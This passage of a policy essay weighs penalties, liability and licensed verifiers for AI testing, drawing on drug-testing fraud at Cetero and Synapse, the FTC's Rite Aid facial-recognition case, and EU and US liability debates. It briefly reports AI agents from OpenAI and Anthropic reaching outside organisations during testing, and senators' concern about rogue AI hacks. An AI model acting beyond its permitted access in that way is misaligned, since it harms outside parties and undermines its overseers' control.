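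GVK's objection was reasonable, because a copied heart recording does not show that anyone changed the blood results. But a regulator can't easily tell which records dishonest staff left alone. The FDA compromised with Cetero by accepting some studies after an audit and requiring new tests for others. A similar approach would suit the note-summarising assistant. If one reviewer had invented a training record, the developer could have someone else re-read a sample of that reviewer's files before deciding whether to discard all 3,000 checks.

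It is less clear that penalising clients makes testing firms more honest. None of these accounts describes a client discovering the misconduct. *FDA uncovers ‘significant’ data integrity concerns at Indian CRO* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that the FDA has since rejected data from another Indian firm, Raptim Research, and told its clients to repeat their studies too. The penalties may have prevented other frauds without anyone knowing, but they haven't prevented them all.

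One reason may be that each client normally sees only its own study. The FDA found the anomalies at Synapse by analysing data from several companies' applications. AI developers that share an evaluator have the same problem, as the Irregular incidents showed, and no regulator routinely compares their results. A client can still ask some useful questions on its own. For example, asking how Cetero paid its chemists would have given a client reason to worry.

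The FDA can also penalise a company without removing its drug from the market. FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024) explains that the agency changed the rating of generics that relied on Synapse to "BX". Doctors can still prescribe them, but the FDA no longer recommends that pharmacists automatically substitute them for the brand-name drug. This probably reduces sales for Synapse's clients without leaving patients short of medicine. The law prevents the FDA from naming those clients, but patients can look up a drug's rating. A BX rating is only a clue that the drug relied on Synapse, since many drugs have that rating for other reasons.

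Most AI products have no approval to lose, but the hospitals' agreement could create a similar penalty. If a tester's results proved unreliable, the developer would have to stop using them in sales, tell every customer that had relied on them, and pay another tester to repeat the test by a fixed date. The deadline is important because Watson kept its approval for nine years.

### Rite Aid's facial recognition

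In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had deployed a facial recognition system without testing it. Rite Aid used the system from 2012 to 2020 to look for people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other crimes. When the system reported a match, employees would follow the customer, order them to leave or call the police. According to federal officials cited in Claims Journal's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (2023), staff also accused people in front of their friends and families.

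The FTC's complaint alleged that Rite Aid's system produced thousands of false matches, and that these were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group than in areas where white residents were. The complaint also said that the system matched some customers to people Rite Aid had added to its database because of incidents thousands of miles away, and that it flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country. Anyone reviewing a week's alerts from all the stores would probably have noticed the same person appearing repeatedly.

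Rite Aid had bought its facial recognition technology from two vendors. Its contract with the first stated that the vendor made "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of the technology. According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not ask whether that vendor had tested the system's accuracy. The agency treated the disclaimer as a reason for Rite Aid to be more careful. A deployer that accepts an AI developer's "as-is" terms has the same reason to be careful, because the terms may protect the developer without excusing the deployer.

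The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. To use such a system after that, it must first set up a programme to monitor the risks, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. It must also stop using the technology if it can't control the risks to customers. Rite Aid disputed the allegations, which it said concerned a pilot that it ran in a limited number of stores and had ended more than three years earlier.

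The complaint did not name the vendors, according to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*. Published accounts of the case report no action against either vendor and mention no compensation for the people whom staff wrongly accused. The deployer lost the use of the technology, while the companies that supplied it apparently faced no penalty.

Rite Aid had also been under an FTC order since 2010 to protect customers' personal information. The complaint, FTC (2023), alleged that the company had broken this order by not choosing suppliers carefully and not requiring proper safeguards in their contracts. If so, the order was not enough to make the company supervise its suppliers.

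### Google's argument that users can check

According to security researcher Bruce Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), a German court ruled in June 2026 that Google is liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Google had argued that users can check the information themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. The ruling may not be final.

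Google's defence resembles the contract terms that require healthcare customers to verify every output. It has some merit when the user is a doctor who can easily open the full file. But a summary doesn't save time if the doctor has to re-read the file to check it, so a developer can't reasonably sell summaries as time-savers and expect doctors to check every one. The defence is weaker still when the injured person isn't the user. The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender, and he had no way to check what strangers would read about him.

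Google was both developer and deployer in the German case, so the case does not settle how the two should divide liability. Air Canada was a deployer whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused to give. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and lost. Schneier draws the general rule that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it, as an employee would. This rule gives an injured person someone to sue, but on its own would leave the hospital paying for a fault that only the developer could have found.

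### The dispute over AI liability

The US administration would rather rely on existing liability law than write new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that this would work better, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). On 9 October 2026 the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It did not say what would happen to developers that failed to do so.

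Eastland also reports that some legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough. Courts have decided few cases on how careful an AI developer must be, or on who pays for harm when the developer built the model and another company gave it instructions. That uncertainty might make both companies cautious, but it might equally lead each to assume that the other would pay. It also favours large companies, which can afford a long lawsuit.

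Several US senators from both parties want to make developers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that they argue this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by AI agents. Criminal liability could deter managers who would treat a fine as a business cost. But the law would have to distinguish recklessness from honest mistakes, or few competent people would agree to run dangerous tests.

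On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it can impose fines. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission is looking into incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents reached outside organisations during testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told Jahangir that the Commission had also asked developers, reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, about their safety practices. The reported inquiries concern developers, much as drug regulators acted mainly against the testing firms' clients.

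A fine does not compensate anyone whose systems an agent has damaged. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make compensation claims easier, but later withdrew it. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, is among those who see a gap and want new legislation. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Their positions are partly about different problems, because a law can reduce accidents and still leave the victims of the rest without a remedy.

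The EU has also adopted a new Product Liability Directive that covers software. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. The patient with the penicillin allergy could therefore struggle to prove a claim if the hospital and the developer hadn't kept the records.

### Whether penalties would improve testing

A penalty improves testing if the party that decides whether to run a test would expect to lose more by skipping it than by paying for it. Suppose a $200,000 test of the note-summarising assistant would cut the chance of a $5 million injury claim from 10% to 4%. The test would save an average of $300,000 (6% of $5 million), so it is worth running. But the party making the decision may save much less.

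| Who would pay the claim | Average saving to that party | Would it pay for the test alone? |
|---|---|---|
| One party pays it all | $300,000 | Yes |
| Developer and hospital group pay half each | $150,000 each | No |
| One party pays, but only a third of injuries lead to a claim | $100,000 | No |
| One party pays, but has only $1 million | $60,000 | No |

Splitting the liability can therefore leave a worthwhile test undone, even though both companies would pay for an injury. They could solve this by sharing the cost of the test, since each would pay $100,000 and save $150,000. This is another reason the duty table has a "Pays" column.

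Larger penalties could make up for injuries that never lead to a claim, but only if the company can pay them. A start-up with $1 million can lose no more than that, whether the claim is for $5 million or $50 million. Requiring it to carry insurance would help, particularly if the insurer asked to see the test results before setting the premium.

A rule that penalised only deployers would let vendors sell products with a disclaimer and pay nothing when the products fail, as Rite Aid's vendors apparently did. Small clinics would have to accept that risk because they lack the bargaining power of banks. Penalising only developers, though, would do nothing about a hospital that moved its allergy field.

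It makes more sense to penalise each organisation for failing in the duties it controls, including an evaluator that does careless or dishonest work. The FDA took this approach in its letters about ceftobiprole, faulting both the sponsor and the contract research organisation. An injured patient should still be able to claim the whole amount from either the developer or the hospital, which can then settle their shares between themselves.

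### Penalties that arrive late and discourage disclosure

Penalties usually come long after the testing failed. Cetero's misconduct began in or around 2005, and the FDA wrote to its clients in 2011. Rite Aid settled more than three years after it stopped using facial recognition. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so a court could be judging a system that nobody uses any more.

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) raises the related problem that AI agents have no career to protect, whereas a person may avoid a risky act for fear of losing their job. Liability can affect what an agent does only if the organisation turns the threat of a lawsuit into access limits, approval steps and records before the agent acts. Otherwise, he writes, liability arrives "mainly as a postmortem fact", after the agent has acted.

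The delay before penalties arrive is a good argument for checks before deployment, but it doesn't make late penalties useless. A company that expects to pay in five years has a reason to test now. That reason is weaker if its managers expect to have left by then, so penalties that take effect quickly, such as having to withdraw a safety claim, would influence them more than a lawsuit would.

The other objection is that penalties discourage companies from reporting problems. Cetero Research (2011) complained that it had investigated its own laboratory and reported the problem to the FDA, which then took sweeping action against its work. Its former lawyer blamed the FDA for the collapse of the company and its successor. Other testing firms might conclude that they should avoid examining their own data too closely.

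Cetero reported the allegations a few days after the employee had phoned the FDA, so it may have acted because it expected the agency to find out anyway. This weakens its complaint. Still, a regulator that fined companies by the number of incidents they disclosed would punish the more careful developer, because a developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will find more incidents than one that searches none.

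The penalty for hiding an incident should therefore be much larger than the penalty for the incident itself. A regulator could reduce the fine for a company that reported promptly and helped the people affected, and increase it for one that waited. The Super Intelligence Force was right to warn against late disclosure, but a company can't weigh the risk of staying silent if it doesn't know the penalty. Regulators also need a source of information other than the company, because a company that expects never to be caught will ignore even a huge fine. In Cetero's case that source was an employee, so protecting whistleblowers may do as much for honest testing as raising the penalties.

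### Licensed verifiers

Because penalties come late, some lawmakers want independent checks on AI systems earlier. An independent verification organisation would be a licensed body of experts that assesses whether a system meets set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues describe several plans besides California's voluntary scheme. Connecticut has created a pilot for up to five such organisations, and Virginia is studying the idea. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by a verifier licensed through the Department of Commerce.

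Most of these plans concern the most powerful models and catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues argue that verifiers should also check ordinary systems where people use them, if the possible harm is serious enough. The same model might need a check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. They want each finding to state which version and uses the verifier examined, and what it did not examine. A hospital could then see whether the finding covered its own wards, and a developer could not honestly present one good result as approval of all its products.

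Licensing would also let a regulator revoke an evaluator's licence for bad testing, which would give the evaluator a reason to resist a developer that wanted a favourable report. The developer would still be the customer if it chose and paid the evaluator, so Kalkar and colleagues also discuss a common fund that would separate the payer from the evaluator.

But Cetero, GVK and Synapse were also specialist firms, separate from the companies whose products they tested, and their work was still dishonest. A few licensed verifiers serving every large developer could fail in the same way, and customers might trust them more than they trust an unlicensed evaluator. The regulator would need to inspect the verifiers' raw records, occasionally repeat a test, and keep a list of every system each verifier had approved. When the FDA rejected Cetero's work, it had to ask the drug companies which applications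 had used that work, because the agency's own records were mostly on paper.

A licensing law should also specify what happens to those systems if the verifier loses its licence. If a medicine tested by Synapse was critical and patients had no good alternative, EU countries could postpone its suspension for up to two years, but the company selling it had to supply new data within one year. Hospitals may come to depend on an AI system in a similar way. The note-summarising assistant is an easier case, because doctors can go back to reading the full files while someone else repeats the tests.

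Some developers may want a verifier's approval to protect them from lawsuits. This protection would encourage them to get tested, but also to look for the most lenient verifier. A patient injured by a fault the verifier missed might also get no compensation. A court could instead treat the approval as evidence that the developer had taken care, and give it less weight if the developer had withheld information or changed the model since the test.
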